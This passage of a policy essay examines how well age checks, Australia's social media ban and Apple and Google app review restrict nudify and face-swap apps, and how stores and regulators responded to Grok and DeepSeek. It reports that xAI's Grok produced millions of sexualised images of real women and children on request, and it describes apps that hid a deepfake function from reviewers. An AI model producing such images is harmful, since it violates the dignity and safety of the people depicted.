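Children may not admit to evading a rule, so the Gambling Commission, which has also studied children's use of VPNs, tried a list experiment. One group sees a list of ordinary statements, and the other sees the same list plus a sensitive one. Each child says only how many of the statements are true of them. The difference between the two groups' averages is an estimate of the share for whom the sensitive statement is true, and no child has to admit to it directly.

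Ofcom's *Children's Passive Online Measurement* (2026) used tracking software to record which sites and apps 701 British children aged 8 to 14 opened over 28 days, between October 2025 and March 2026. Of these children, 8% opened a pornography site at least once. Half of that group, 4% of the whole sample, opened only sites with age checks. The other half opened at least one site without a check and so most likely saw pornography.

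Most visits were very short, with 65% under ten seconds, and many children tried site after site. Five had also taken part in the previous year's study, before Pornhub introduced its check. Their visits to Pornhub fell from 122 to 8, but four of the five visited more sites than before. One 14-year-old boy had visited only Pornhub in the first study, for 26 minutes. In the second he visited 25 sites in an hour, and spent nearly half that hour on one with no check. The study may miss some evasion, because turning on a VPN on an iPhone turns off the tracker.

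### Australia's ban on social media for under-16s

Since December 10, 2025, ten large platforms in Australia, including YouTube, TikTok and Instagram, have had to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from holding accounts. Companies risk fines of up to A$49.5 million, but children and parents face no penalty. *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia* (2026), from the country's online safety regulator, eSafety, gives an early count that covers only the first half of December.

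Children who lose their accounts may still use the platforms. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) surveyed the same 803 children aged 10 to 15 just before the ban and about three months into it. The share with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%. The share who had used such a platform in the past four weeks fell much less, from 85.9% to 81.5%, since children can watch some of these platforms without logging in or borrow a parent's account. About three in five still used social media every day, as before.

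The 357 children who still had an account could give more than one reason why. Half said the platform had never asked them to confirm their age, 37% had an account that listed them as 16 or older, 18% had passed an age check that got their age wrong, and only 7.4% had used a VPN. Most of these children did not have to get round any safeguard. eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), a report on platforms' compliance, found that some platforms let under-16s repeat the same age check until they passed.

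Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*, tried to isolate the effect of the law. They surveyed 408 adolescents before and after the ban and compared those just under 16 with those just over, assuming that teenagers a few months apart in age differ in little except whether the ban applies to them. They found no sign of a jump in social media use at the cut-off. The study was too imprecise to support news reports that the ban had little impact. It estimated that the ban lowered the chance of daily use by 5 percentage points, but the margin of error ran from a 92-point decrease to an 83-point increase because only 87 of the teenagers were close enough to the cut-off to be included in the estimate.

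The study's simpler figures are more informative. Daily use fell from 78% to 69% among 14- and 15-year-olds but rose from 80% to 89% among those 16 and over, so the ban may have had some effect. Among under-16s, 15% to 19% had used a fake account, and only 2% to 3% had used a VPN or similar tool.

A later survey had similar results to the regulator's. Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026) describes a July 2026 study of 136 teenagers aged 14 and 15. Of these, 57 had lost an account, but 105 had kept one or opened a new one, and their daily use was about the same as that of a different group surveyed in 2024.

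The government blames the companies. The communications minister, Anika Wells, said in March that "Big tech is failing to obey the laws," according to eNCA's *Australia teen social media ban has little impact* (2026). The age-check industry's trade body, AVPA, similarly argues in *BMJ publishes research confirming age assurance is not being deployed in Australia* that the platforms had barely switched the checks on, so the law has not yet had a proper test. AVPA has an interest in selling more checks, but the children's own answers support its claim.

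On a more pessimistic reading, better enforcement would still have to overcome the influence of friends. BFI's *Why Bans Fail* (2026) summarises a survey of 507 Australians aged 14 to 18 by economists and psychologists at Chicago and elsewhere, who estimated compliance among 14- and 15-year-olds at about 27%. In a companion survey, teenagers said on average that about three-quarters of their peers would have to comply before they would do so themselves. Given what teenagers now believe about their peers, the researchers calculated that compliance would settle at about 18%. Teenagers also saw those who complied as less popular, so the most influential were staying on the platforms. The calculation relies on hypothetical answers and assumes that enforcement stays the same, but it explains why a partly enforced ban on something social might weaken over time.

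Of the children, 65.4% told eSafety that the ban had had no impact on them, and most reported little or no change in their wellbeing. As a side effect, among children who had used social media in the past month, the share whose parents didn't know they used it rose from 23.3% to 33.3%.

### Does a partial barrier still help?

Supporters of these controls can fairly reply that no barrier has to be perfect. The Australian government compared its social media ban to minimum drinking ages, which many teenagers also break, according to iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026). On this view, a barrier is useful because it prevents accidental exposure and deters people who are only mildly curious.

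According to *Exploring the Feasibility and Acceptability of Technological Interventions*, most young people first see pornography by accident, before they first look for it on purpose at a median age of about 13, and the shock may make accidental viewing more harmful. The Woodhull Freedom Foundation, which campaigns for fewer restrictions, also says in *Minors are Not Accessing Porn at Unprecedented Levels* (2024) that accidental viewing is more common than deliberate viewing, and that filters can reduce accidental viewing if families use them well.

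The evidence that site-level checks prevent accidental exposure is stronger than the evidence that home filters do. In 2018, British teenagers with home filters had seen no less of the material filters are meant to block than those without. If filters prevented many accidents, they should have seen at least somewhat less. But those teenagers were 14 and 15, an age when many have started looking on purpose, so the finding is weaker evidence about nine-year-olds. The 2010 survey included younger children and found a small benefit, though part of it was due to age.

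In the British tracking study, half the children who opened a pornography site saw only age checks, which is a gain if some of them got there by accident. Some probably did, since pop-up windows counted as visits if they stayed open for more than a second, and 3% of all the children visited a pornography site without ever arriving from a search engine. But another 5% arrived from a search engine at least once, so most of the children who reached these sites were looking for them. The study counted visits to pornography sites, but a child is probably more likely to stumble on a sexual image in a group chat or a social feed, where those sites' age checks do nothing.

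The barriers worked best against casual use. British visits fell by a third, and 13% of the Australian children surveyed had an account before the ban but none three months later, though another 5% had gained one. Heavy use is harder to reduce. A tenth of the British children who visited pornography sites accounted for 78% of the group's time on them, even after the regulator excluded one child with far higher use than the rest. The American shift to sites that ignored the law suggests that barriers can also push people towards worse sites.

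Barnes and colleagues also suggest patience, because a ban may do more for young children who have never had an account than for teenagers who have to give one up, and a three-month study is too short to show that.

### Which uses of AI are accidental and which are deliberate?

Children sometimes come across sexual AI content without looking for it. A classmate might post a fake nude in a group chat, or a chatbot that a child uses for homework might turn sexual without prompting. Blurring the picture or setting stricter defaults on the chatbot should help here because the child isn't trying to get around these protections.

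The next group is casual users, such as a teenager who downloads a nudify app because of an advert or as a joke. Removing the app from a store should put off some of them by making it harder to get. However, the American figures show that people moved easily to sites that had ignored the law, and would-be users of a nudify app could do the same if they could still find a similar service by searching.

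Adults who want sexual images of a particular woman and people looking for a model with no safeguards are both determined to find what they want, so the American VPN figures are the better guide to their behaviour.

It is harder to predict how many minors would get round a ban on companion chatbots. Regular users who lose access may try hard to regain it, as many teenagers did with social media. But friends are much of the reason teenagers stay on Instagram, and a chatbot works just as well if none of their friends use it. Minors might therefore evade a ban on companions less often than they evade Australia's social media ban, though nobody has tested this. The Australian studies also offer some evidence that restricting social media did not drive children to chatbots. eSafety found no significant change in how often children used them, and in Barnes and colleagues' survey, more adolescents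 reported spending less time with AI companions than reported spending more.

A teenager who evades an age check on a pornography site mostly affects himself, but one who evades a ban on nudify apps can make fake nude images of everyone in his class. If use of these apps is as concentrated among a few heavy users as the time children spent on pornography sites, deterring most of the casual users would not prevent most of the images.

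## Can app review tell which AI apps are harmful?

Nudify apps are a good test of app review because both stores already ban them. *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores*, a January 2026 report by the watchdog group Tech Transparency Project, quotes Google's ban on apps that "claim to undress people or see through clothing", even as a prank, and Apple's ban on "overtly sexual or pornographic material". Any nudify app available in either store is one that review missed, and outsiders can find such apps by installing and trying apps from the stores. Several groups did so in 2026.

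### The face-swap audit

The most careful of these tests covered face-swap apps, which put one person's face onto another person's body. Developers mostly sell them for making jokes, but the same function can put a classmate's face on a nude body. In *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe*, Daffalla, Chao and Zeng (2026) tested how many of these apps would refuse to make such an image.

The three researchers, from Cornell and Georgetown universities, searched both stores for "face swap" and collected 420 apps, 210 from each. They could test 155 of them. Of the other 265, 82 had no face-swap function, 50 only let users put a face into pictures the developer supplied, 43 were no longer in the store, and 38 crashed or otherwise failed. The rest worked only with video, live or group pictures, were not in English, or would not run on the test phones.

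The researchers then tested each app as an ordinary user could, giving it a picture of a clothed person and a picture of a nude body and asking it to swap the faces. They paid when an app charged. They used four pairs of pictures, covering men and women with light and dark skin. All the pictures were AI-generated, so none showed a real person. When an app returned a vague error, the researchers repeated the swap with clothed pictures, and if that worked, they counted the nude swap as blocked.

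| Result | Apple's store (85 apps) | Google Play (70 apps) | Both (155 apps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made all four nude swaps | 68 (80%) | 41 (59%) | 109 (70%) |
| Made some of them | 7 (8%) | 9 (13%) | 16 (10%) |
| Refused all four | 10 (12%) | 20 (29%) | 30 (19%) |

Sixteen apps had a filter that worked only some of the time. In eight of them, it failed only on a picture of a dark-skinned person, and in three, only on a picture of a light-skinned person. Some other apps displayed a warning against explicit pictures and then made the picture anyway. The researchers never tried to trick a filter, so the 30 apps that passed might still fail if a user tried to.

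Apple's apps did worse than Google's, and if the two stores were alike, a difference this large would occur by chance only about once in 80 tries. The researchers suggest the difference may be due to Google's policy, which requires apps that generate content with AI to stop users from making material Google restricts, such as sexual images. Apple had no rule specific to generative AI when the audit ran. Yet 41 of the 70 apps on Google Play appear to have broken Google's requirement, so the rule was at best partly effective. The difference could also come from the search, which used a single phrase and may have found different kinds of app in each store.

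### Why the store page gives no warning

None of the 109 unsafe apps described itself as a nudify tool. *Most faceswap apps in the Apple and Google stores could be used*, an article in Indicator, a news site about online deception, quotes a typical description: "Want to make your friends laugh?" A reviewer who worked from descriptions would have approved all of the apps, and Google's ban on apps that "claim to" undress people would not have covered them.

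Subtler hints in app descriptions don't help reviewers much. The researchers sorted the 155 descriptions by the uses they promoted, and 45 suggested swapping faces with friends or family. Of those 45 apps, 33 (73%) were unsafe, only slightly more than the 70% expected from picking apps at random. A reviewer who rejected all 45 would have missed 76 unsafe apps and rejected 7 of the 30 safe ones. Of the 63 apps that suggested celebrities, 79% were unsafe, but rejecting them would still have missed more than half of the unsafe apps. The researchers found no statistically reliable link between advertised uses and safety.

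Terms of service were also a poor guide. The researchers could find terms for only 106 of the 155 apps. Of the 52 apps whose terms forbade explicit content, 36 (69%) made all four pictures. A developer can copy such a clause from a template in a minute, but building a working filter takes effort. Popularity was not a useful guide either. The most popular app in the set, with over 100 million installs on Android, refused three of the four pairs and accepted the fourth.

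A reviewer who swaps two ordinary faces sees a joke app that works as described. The missing safeguard shows up only if the reviewer deliberately uploads a nude picture. In 61 of the 109 unsafe apps, testing this also required paying first.

Some of the best evidence that an app is harmful appears outside the app store. According to Indicator, many face-swap developers keep their store descriptions tame but advertise on pornography sites and social media to people who want fake nudes.

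### Searching the stores as a customer

In each of three 2026 investigations, Tech Transparency Project staff searched the stores as a customer would, installed apps that came up, and asked the apps to undress AI-generated women. The group published its first report in January, *Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps* in April, and *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify* in October.

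| | January | April | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | "Nudify", "undress" and similar terms, plus a list of apps from the broadcaster CNBC | First 10 results for 7 terms | First 15 results for 14 terms, on accounts for a 13-year-old boy |
| Nudify apps found | 47 on Apple's store, 55 on Google's | 18 of 46 on Apple's, 20 of 49 on Google's | 135 across both stores |
| Lifetime downloads of those apps | 705 million | 483 million | 5.5 billion |
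| Removed afterwards | 28 by Apple, 31 by Google | 15 by Apple, 7 by Google | Some by both, with no total |

The 102 listings in the January totals were for 64 different apps, because 38 apps were in both stores. The group also counted apps that would put a woman in a bikini, which is a wider definition than the audit's. But it used only free features, so it may have missed apps that charged for the function.

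In April, about 40% of the results in each store for searches like "nudify" and "deepnude" could digitally undress a woman. The figure shows how easily someone who wants such an app can find one, but it can't be applied to AI apps in general. The stores also helped people find these apps. Apple's autocomplete suggestions led to nine more and Google's to two, and three of the Apple searches put an advert for one at the top of the results.

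Publicity changed some apps. Three that had produced nudes in January refused when the group tried them again for the April report, though they still produced bikini pictures. One developer in Tokyo, whose app sent pictures to xAI's Grok model, said he'd had "no idea" that the model could produce such content, and tightened the moderation settings. Grok's own app refused the group's requests.

By October both stores had blocked searches for "nudify", "undress", "deepnude" and "deepfake". The group also searched for ordinary phrases, such as "AI photo editor" and "AI video generator", and still found 135 apps.

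That change in search terms probably explains most of the jump in downloads, from 483 million to 5.5 billion in six months. Ordinary phrases bring up mainstream photo and video editors, which have far more users. The totals, from the analytics firm AppMagic, count everyone who ever downloaded the apps, including people who only wanted to edit ordinary photos. If one download in a thousand led to a fake nude, 5.5 billion downloads would mean 5.5 million abusive users, and if one in ten did, it would mean 550 million. We can't tell from the data which figure is closer. The same caution applies to Indicator's report that the audit's unsafe apps had almost 60 million downloads on Google Play.

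### Age ratings that developers set themselves

Both stores base an app's age rating on the developer's own description, so the rating doesn't reflect capabilities the developer leaves out. The April investigation found 31 nudify apps rated suitable for minors, and Engadget's *Apple and Google reportedly still offer dozens of AI ‘nudify’ apps* reported that Apple listed some for children as young as four.

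The October investigation tested whether parental controls would block the apps. On one account in each store, the group limited the boy to apps rated suitable for 13-year-olds and required a parent to approve each download. Those accounts could still get 24 of the apps from Apple and 51 from Google, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nudify Apps on Apple and Google Teen Accounts* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's coverage. The controls worked as designed, but the ratings they relied on were wrong, and a parent asked to approve a photo editor rated 13+ has no particular reason to refuse.

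Google's spokesman, Dan Jackson, said in April that the International Age Rating Coalition, not Google, sets the ratings on Google Play. Those ratings are still based on developers' own answers about their apps. Some developers raised their ratings only after the group contacted them. One of them, whose app Google Play listed as suitable for everyone, said it would change the rating to 18+.

### Apps that show reviewers one interface and users another

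Face-swap apps get through review because reviewers don't try the harmful use. Other developers deliberately hide it. If an app loads its screens from the developer's server, the server can send a harmless screen to reviewers and a different one to users.

The best-documented case comes from AI Forensics, a nonprofit that investigates technology platforms. *日常AI工具暗藏性深偽功能 研究揭廣告與商店審核漏洞* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes findings by the nonprofit's researcher Paul Bouchaud. One app on Google Play offered hairstyles and outfits to people who installed it from its ordinary store page, but people who arrived through certain adverts on Meta's platforms could get a different interface that made sexual images. Bouchaud found 444 linked app records through shared settings on the websites behind the app.

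Not all of the 444 apps were listed at once. On September 11, 2026, 27 were still on Google Play and 21 on Apple's store. Apple removed 19 apps after WIRED, which also investigated the network, sent it the network's web domains. Google had removed most of its listings before WIRED got in touch. *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the researchers traced the apps to Chinese developers and a company in Hong Kong.

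Apple and Bouchaud disagree about when the deception took place. *More Than 400 Apps and Domains Hid Abusive Deepfake Tools, Investigation Finds* (Patel, 2026) quotes Bouchaud's view that the operator "cloaked" the apps to get them through review. Apple's spokesman, Adam Dema, said the apps followed the rules when Apple reviewed them, and that the developers later changed the website that supplied their content. If Bouchaud is right, a reviewer who opened the apps through an advert, as customers did, might have caught them, whereas more careful review before launch would not have helped if Apple is right. Each account could be true of different apps, and the researchers did not identify every condition that triggered the hidden interface.

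Apps were hiding their real purpose before AI image tools existed. *Understanding iOS-based Crowdturfing Through Hidden UI Analysis*, a 2019 security paper, describes iPhone apps that used innocent-looking screens to hide a trade in paid work such as manipulating app rankings. Bouchaud's work is encouraging in one respect, because he linked hundreds of apps from outside, using website settings and adverts, while Apple and Google hold better evidence, including the developers' accounts and payment details.

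Concealed apps are probably the smaller part of the problem, at least by downloads. Patel puts the 27 concealed apps on Google Play at just over 350,000 downloads in total, compared with almost 60 million for the face-swap apps that concealed nothing but had no filter. The people who installed the concealed apps may have been more likely to misuse them, though, since many probably came from adverts promoting that misuse.

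### What Apple and Google changed

Apple rewrote its App Store rules on October 16, 2026, three days after the Tech Transparency Project asked it to comment on the October findings. Mendes (2026), in *Apple's new App Store rules crack down on AI nudification*, says the changes target harmful content and attempts to deceive reviewers.

Apple now explicitly includes intimate images made without consent, AI-made ones among them, in its moderation rule, number 1.2. Rechsteiner (2026), in *Apple verschärft App-Store-Regeln gegen Nudify-Apps und KI-Deepfakes*, reports that apps must actively prevent and remove such images or face removal themselves. The rule has four requirements, according to IT之家's *苹果App Store新规落地，AI深度伪造迎来最严审核* (2026), a Chinese technology site's report:

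- a way to filter objectionable material before it appears in the app
- a way to report offensive content and get a timely response
- the power to shut out users who post it
- published contact details

Apple also added rule 2.5.19, which bans apps that hide their purpose during review and switch on a harmful function afterwards. Developers who break it can lose their accounts as well as their apps.

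The second change is smaller than it looks, because Apple's 2024 guidelines already banned "hidden, dormant, or undocumented features" and the 2025 version threatened to expel developers who tricked reviewers. Naming the offence may make it easier to punish, but the difficulty has always been detecting it.

The change to rule 1.2 could matter more, depending on how Apple interprets it. The rule applies to apps with user-generated content or social networking. The apps in the face-swap audit make pictures but don't host them or share them with other users, so a developer could argue that the rule doesn't cover them. If Apple applies it to any app that makes pictures from a user's photo, the 68 apps on its store that made every nude swap would have to add a filter or be removed.

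Google already had the broader rule, and its replies to the three investigations concern enforcement. In October Jackson said that when Google detects violations or people report them, it investigates and takes "swift action". By then Google had suspended some of the apps and restricted related search terms. Apple declined to comment in April. In October it called adding a nudify feature after review "a malicious tactic known as bait-and-switch". That describes the AI Forensics network well, but it doesn't fit a face-swap app that never had a filter and behaved the same way when Apple approved it.

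### Why rejection counts do not measure accuracy

Both companies point to the large numbers of apps they reject, about 23% of submissions in Apple's case. These counts don't measure the accuracy of app review, because they leave out how many harmful apps were approved and how many rejected apps were harmless.

The number of apps a store rejects doesn't show how many harmful ones it let through. If two stores each rejected 1,000 nudify apps in a year, but one let 100 through and the other 9,000, their published rejection figures would be identical. A rise in rejections is just as hard to interpret, since it could come from stricter reviewers, more bad apps, or the same developers trying again. Also, only about 7% of Apple's rejections came under its safety rules.

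The face-swap audit is the right kind of measurement for underblocking, because the researchers checked apps that had passed review. To measure overblocking, someone would have to check a random sample of rejected apps, which only the stores can draw. Either company could give such a sample to an outside team and publish the result without revealing trade secrets.

Journalists and campaigners seem to do much of the work of finding nudify apps. Pal (2026) reports in *Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally undress anyone* that Apple removed 360 apps for sexual content in all of 2025, and 62 in 2026 after the January and April reports and WIRED's inquiry, not counting several it took down in July after San Francisco's legal action. Apple and Google also removed 43 apps that Indicator had flagged. The years and categories of these counts don't match exactly.

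### What could the stores do about dual-use apps?

Banning all face-swap apps is the simplest rule to enforce, since a reviewer can usually recognise one from its description. A ban would remove all 109 unsafe apps among the 155 in the audit. It would also wrongly remove the 30 that refused every nude swap, and arguably the 16 with faulty filters that their developers could repair. Another 50 apps offered only the developer's own pictures, none of them nude, although 22 apps included sexually suggestive ones.

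A ban on face swaps would also miss other apps that can be misused. Tools that fill in part of a photo can make fake nudes of someone too, and so can general image models that take written instructions. Indicator's *AI companion apps are a nonconsensual nightmare* describes almost 500 apps for building chatbot partners, many with weak protection against copying a real person. A ban wide enough to cover all of these would also remove most photo editors.

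Courts could hold developers liable without changing the stores' catalogues, but many developers may be hard to reach. Only 3 of the 70 Android apps in the audit came from developers in the United States, with the rest from India, China, Vietnam and elsewhere, and several of the Tech Transparency Project's emails to developers bounced. American law also fits these apps poorly, as Daffalla and colleagues explain. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 requires platforms that host nonconsensual explicit images to remove them within 48 hours, but it probably doesn't cover an app that only makes them. A law against the software itself could violate the First Amendment, because explicit images made with consent are legal. Minnesota passed the first state ban on nudify apps in April 2026, and it may become the test case.

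The researchers see one way to hold developers liable under existing law. Section 230, the American statute that shields online services from liability for what their users do, doesn't protect a company that materially contributes to illegal content. A developer who markets an unfiltered app with hints about private, risqué face swaps might lose that protection. Wrongful removals caused by the threat of liability would be hard to see. Cautious developers within a court's reach might drop face editing altogether, including for uses nobody objects to, while developers abroad kept offering it.

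The auditors recommend that the stores regularly test a sample of image apps after launch, using AI-made nude pictures. This would remove fewer harmless apps than a ban, because each removal would be based on a picture the app had actually made. It also helps that harmful apps were common in the audit, where 125 of the 155 apps made at least one nude swap. The web filter in the earlier example caught 95% of bad pages and wrongly blocked 5% of good ones. A test with the same error rates would catch about 119 of the 125 apps and wrongly flag one or two of the other 30. If the stores ran that test on every kind of app, and 1 in 1,000 was harmful, about 98% of the flags would be mistakes, so the testing should concentrate on apps that make pictures of people.

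Wrongful removals would then depend mostly on what the testers counted as harmful. The Tech Transparency Project treats a bikini picture as an apparent breach of Google's rules. One developer replied that "swimwear is not sexual content under any standard definition". A store that took the group's view could remove a clothing shop's virtual fitting room. Testers would also need legal protection to handle nude images, even artificial ones, and the researchers ask lawmakers to provide it. An app that hid its harmful features would still pass unless the testers used ordinary accounts and opened it through its adverts.

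Testing needs a standard for apps to meet, and a requirement for built-in safeguards would provide one. Google already has this requirement, and when the audit was published, the EU was provisionally set to ban dual-use apps that lack such safeguards. The 30 apps that refused all four swaps show that developers can meet it. Among apps that charge a fee, the safe ones cost $5.30 on average and the unsafe ones $5.47. Of the four options, requiring a filter and having the stores check it looks the most practical, and it would have dealt with most of the apps in the audit.

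A nudity filter would still lead to mistakes, though more about individual pictures than about apps. It would block an adult who wants to edit her own nude photos, a painter working from a life model, and perhaps a mother's breastfeeding picture, because it can't detect whether the person in the photo agreed. If its threshold were set for nudity, it would also let through a degrading picture of a classmate in underwear. And if it were as uneven as the filters in the 16 partly safe apps, it would protect dark-skinned people less well than others.

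## What happens when an AI app is pulled from the stores?

When Apple or Google pulls an app, new users can't download it and existing users stop getting updates. The copies already on people's phones usually keep working, and so do the developer's website and the model behind it. An app with millions of users can therefore keep most of its audience for weeks after losing its listing. Threatening to remove an app may be more effective than removing it, because a developer who wants to keep the listing may fix the product.

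What happens also depends on whether the store or a government decides to remove the app. A store enforcing its own rules can bargain with the developer by rejecting an update, explaining what is missing and reviewing the next version. A store under a government order can only obey or go to court, and the developer has to settle with the government instead. Regulators also use milder tools, such as formal notices and threats to sue, which leave the decision with the store but make inaction riskier.

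### Grok and Apple's private threat

Elon Musk's company xAI offers Grok as an app, a website and an account on his social network X. In December 2025, anyone on X could reply to a stranger's photo and ask Grok to alter it, and Grok would post the result publicly. Late that month, users began asking it to undress women and children in photos. Requests rose sharply on December 31, after Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini.

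Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok in the nine days that followed, up from 311,762 in the nine days before. They conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of the images sexualised women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a group that researches online abuse, put the number of sexualised images at just over three million, using a definition that also covered men and children.

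On January 9, 2026, three Democratic senators, Ron Wyden, Edward Markey and Ben Ray Luján, asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores until X dealt with the violations (Reuters, *Democratic US senators demand Apple, Google take X and Grok off app*, 2026). Both companies had defended their control over apps by arguing that their stores are safer than direct downloads. The senators wrote that doing nothing "would make a mockery of your moderation practices" (Senator Ron Wyden's office, *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*).

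Neither company removed the apps. Apple had been pressing xAI in private, and it described this to the senators in a letter dated January 30. The public learned of it only in April, when NBC News obtained the letter. The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* and 9to5Mac's *Apple reportedly threatened to remove Grok from the App Store* give the sequence:

1. After complaints and news coverage, Apple found that X and Grok both broke its guidelines and told their developers to plan better moderation.
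2. The developers submitted an update, and Apple rejected it because the "changes didn't go far enough".
3. They sent revised versions of both apps. Apple decided that X had largely fixed its violations, but it rejected Grok again and warned that it could remove the app.
4. After further changes, Apple judged that Grok had "substantially improved" and approved it.

Apple never announced the standard it was applying, so outsiders can't check whether Grok met it. The letter also covers only Apple, not Google's dealings with xAI, though Google kept both apps in its store too.

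### Did Apple's threat change Grok?

X publicly restricted Grok's image features in two steps in January. On January 9, it limited image generation by the Grok account to paying subscribers, while the separate Grok app still made images for free, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). On January 14, X announced that it had blocked the account from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for paying users. It also blocked users from generating such images in places where they are illegal, according to *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026).

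The Next Web attributes these steps to pressure from Apple, but many others were also applying pressure. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok on the weekend of January 10. Britain's regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation on January 12, and California's attorney general opened another on January 14. Blocking the images only where they are illegal looks like a response to governments, since Apple's rule on offensive content doesn't vary with local law.

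Apple's influence is more plausible for the Grok app. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief by the nonprofit AI Forensics, argued that the European Union's law on online platforms covered X but not Grok's app or website. Apple, however, could hold up the app's updates. As of January 20, people could still make sexualised images of individuals with Grok, and its app and website produced far more explicit material than its account on X. By the time of the Tech Transparency Project's April report, the Grok app was refusing the group's requests to undress women.

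Apple's threat did not cover Grok's model. The same April report described the Tokyo developer whose app still made such pictures by sending photos to the model. Apple could also do little about Grok's website. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reported that the site was still hosting the deepfakes months after xAI's promises, and that they disappeared after journalists asked about them.

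### Did the abuse on X fall?

On X the abuse fell sharply in January and then continued at a lower level. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) provides the best later measurement. The researchers collected two million public conversations with Grok between February 19 and March 27 and kept the roughly 50,000 in which it had made an image. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these as likely abuse. One person checked all the flagged conversations and confirmed 1,526 in which a user had asked for an intimate image of a real person and Grok had made it.

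| Period | Source | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 25 to January 1 | AI Forensics | Grok images showing people in minimal clothing | 53% |
| January 13 and 14 | AI Forensics | The same | Under 10% |
| February 19 to March 27 | Fontana and colleagues | Image conversations that produced an intimate picture of a real person | About 3% |

The two AI Forensics figures are comparable, and the number of images also dropped after X limited the feature to subscribers. But the fall had already happened by the day X announced its technical block, so the paywall, an unannounced change or fading interest may explain much of it. The Delft team's 3% isn't comparable with them, because AI Forensics counted what people in the pictures were wearing, whatever the user had asked for, while the Delft team counted requests Grok had carried out. All the Delft data come from after the January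 limits, so the researchers could not tell whether abuse was rising or falling.

NBC News found in April that the volume had dropped significantly since January but documented dozens of new cases over the previous month, according to 9to5Mac.

Much of what remained came from a few users. In the Delft sample, nine of the 839 users produced a fifth of the 1,526 cases. By then X allowed only paying subscribers to make images through the Grok account, so it presumably had payment details for nearly all of the 839. Closing the nine accounts might have prevented more cases than another round of app review.

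The Delft figures also show how much ordinary use removing X would have disrupted. In a sample of about two million conversations, 1,526 were abusive, or about one in 1,300. Most people who use Grok on X want information, a fact-check or an argument. The share of abusive conversations would have been much higher in the first week of January, when Grok was posting hundreds of thousands of images a day, so a brief suspension then would have been easier to defend than a ban in March.

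Sherman (2026), who directs campaigns at the feminist group UltraViolet, complained in *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* that both companies' app stores still carried Grok in December 2026. By then, the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon had sued Elon Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexualised images, according to *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images* (Barmann, 2026).

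Musk's companies sued Apple in 2025, accusing it of suppressing apps like Grok, and moved to drop the case only in September 2026, as Bonk (2026) reported in *Elon Musk's X Corp and SpaceXAI just moved to dismiss their lawsuit*. Their lawsuit suggests that they cared about their place in Apple's store, which gave them a strong reason to avoid removal.

### DeepSeek in Italy, South Korea and Germany

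The chatbot app from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reached the top of Apple's US download chart in January 2025. The app stored users' data in China. Privacy regulators in several countries objected to how it handled that data and responded in three different ways.

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked DeepSeek on January 28 what personal data it collected and where it kept the data. By the next day the app was gone from both stores in Italy. No order had required its removal, and DeepSeek may have withdrawn it. The company told the Garante that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante responded on January 30 by ordering it to stop processing Italians' data. In the first days after the removal, people who already had the app could still open it, and the website stayed reachable.

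DeepSeek did not keep denying that it operated in Italy. The country's competition authority opened a separate case over the company's failure to warn users clearly that its chatbot makes things up, and closed it in January 2026 after DeepSeek made binding commitments.

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission recommended that DeepSeek suspend its app while it fixed its privacy practices, and DeepSeek agreed. Downloads stopped in both stores on February 15, 2025. Existing users kept the app and anyone could use the website, so the commission could only advise people not to type in personal details. It later found that DeepSeek had sent user data, including what people typed to the chatbot, to companies in China and the United States without users' consent. DeepSeek stopped transferring those prompts in April and rewrote its privacy policy, and the app returned to the stores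 on April 28.

The suspension probably had little effect on how many Koreans used DeepSeek, because the novelty had already worn off. Mobile Index, a Korean app-tracking service, counted about 191,000 daily users on January 28 and about 75,000 on February 1, two weeks before the suspension. The suspension did give DeepSeek a reason to change its data practices, which was the commission's aim.

In May 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, asked DeepSeek to stop sending Germans' data to China or withdraw its app from German stores. It did neither, so on June 27 she reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the EU's Digital Services Act. The law lets anyone notify a platform of illegal material, and the platform must promptly assess the notice and decide what to do. A platform that ignores a well-founded notice can lose its protection from liability. Google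 said it was reviewing the notice.

Going through Apple and Google made sense for Kamp because both have large businesses in the EU, while DeepSeek had no office there, which made a fine hard to collect. But in her notice she also asked two private companies to judge a disputed question of data-transfer law, which they can't answer through app review or malware scans.

Removing the app was a better way to enforce this rule than it would be for most AI rules. The regulators objected to where people's conversations went, and the app sent them to DeepSeek's servers. DeepSeek also publishes open-weight models, but a person who runs one at home sends nothing to China, so the regulators had no need to stop that use. Removing the app still left the website, which sent data to the same company.

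### TikTok's 26 days outside the stores

The largest American test involved TikTok, a video app. A law signed in April 2024 gave its Chinese owner, ByteDance, until January 19, 2025, to sell TikTok's American business. After that date, the law barred app stores from distributing or updating the app and internet hosting companies from supporting it, with penalties of up to $5,000 per user. TikTok claimed 170 million American users, so the maximum penalty was theoretically about $850 billion.

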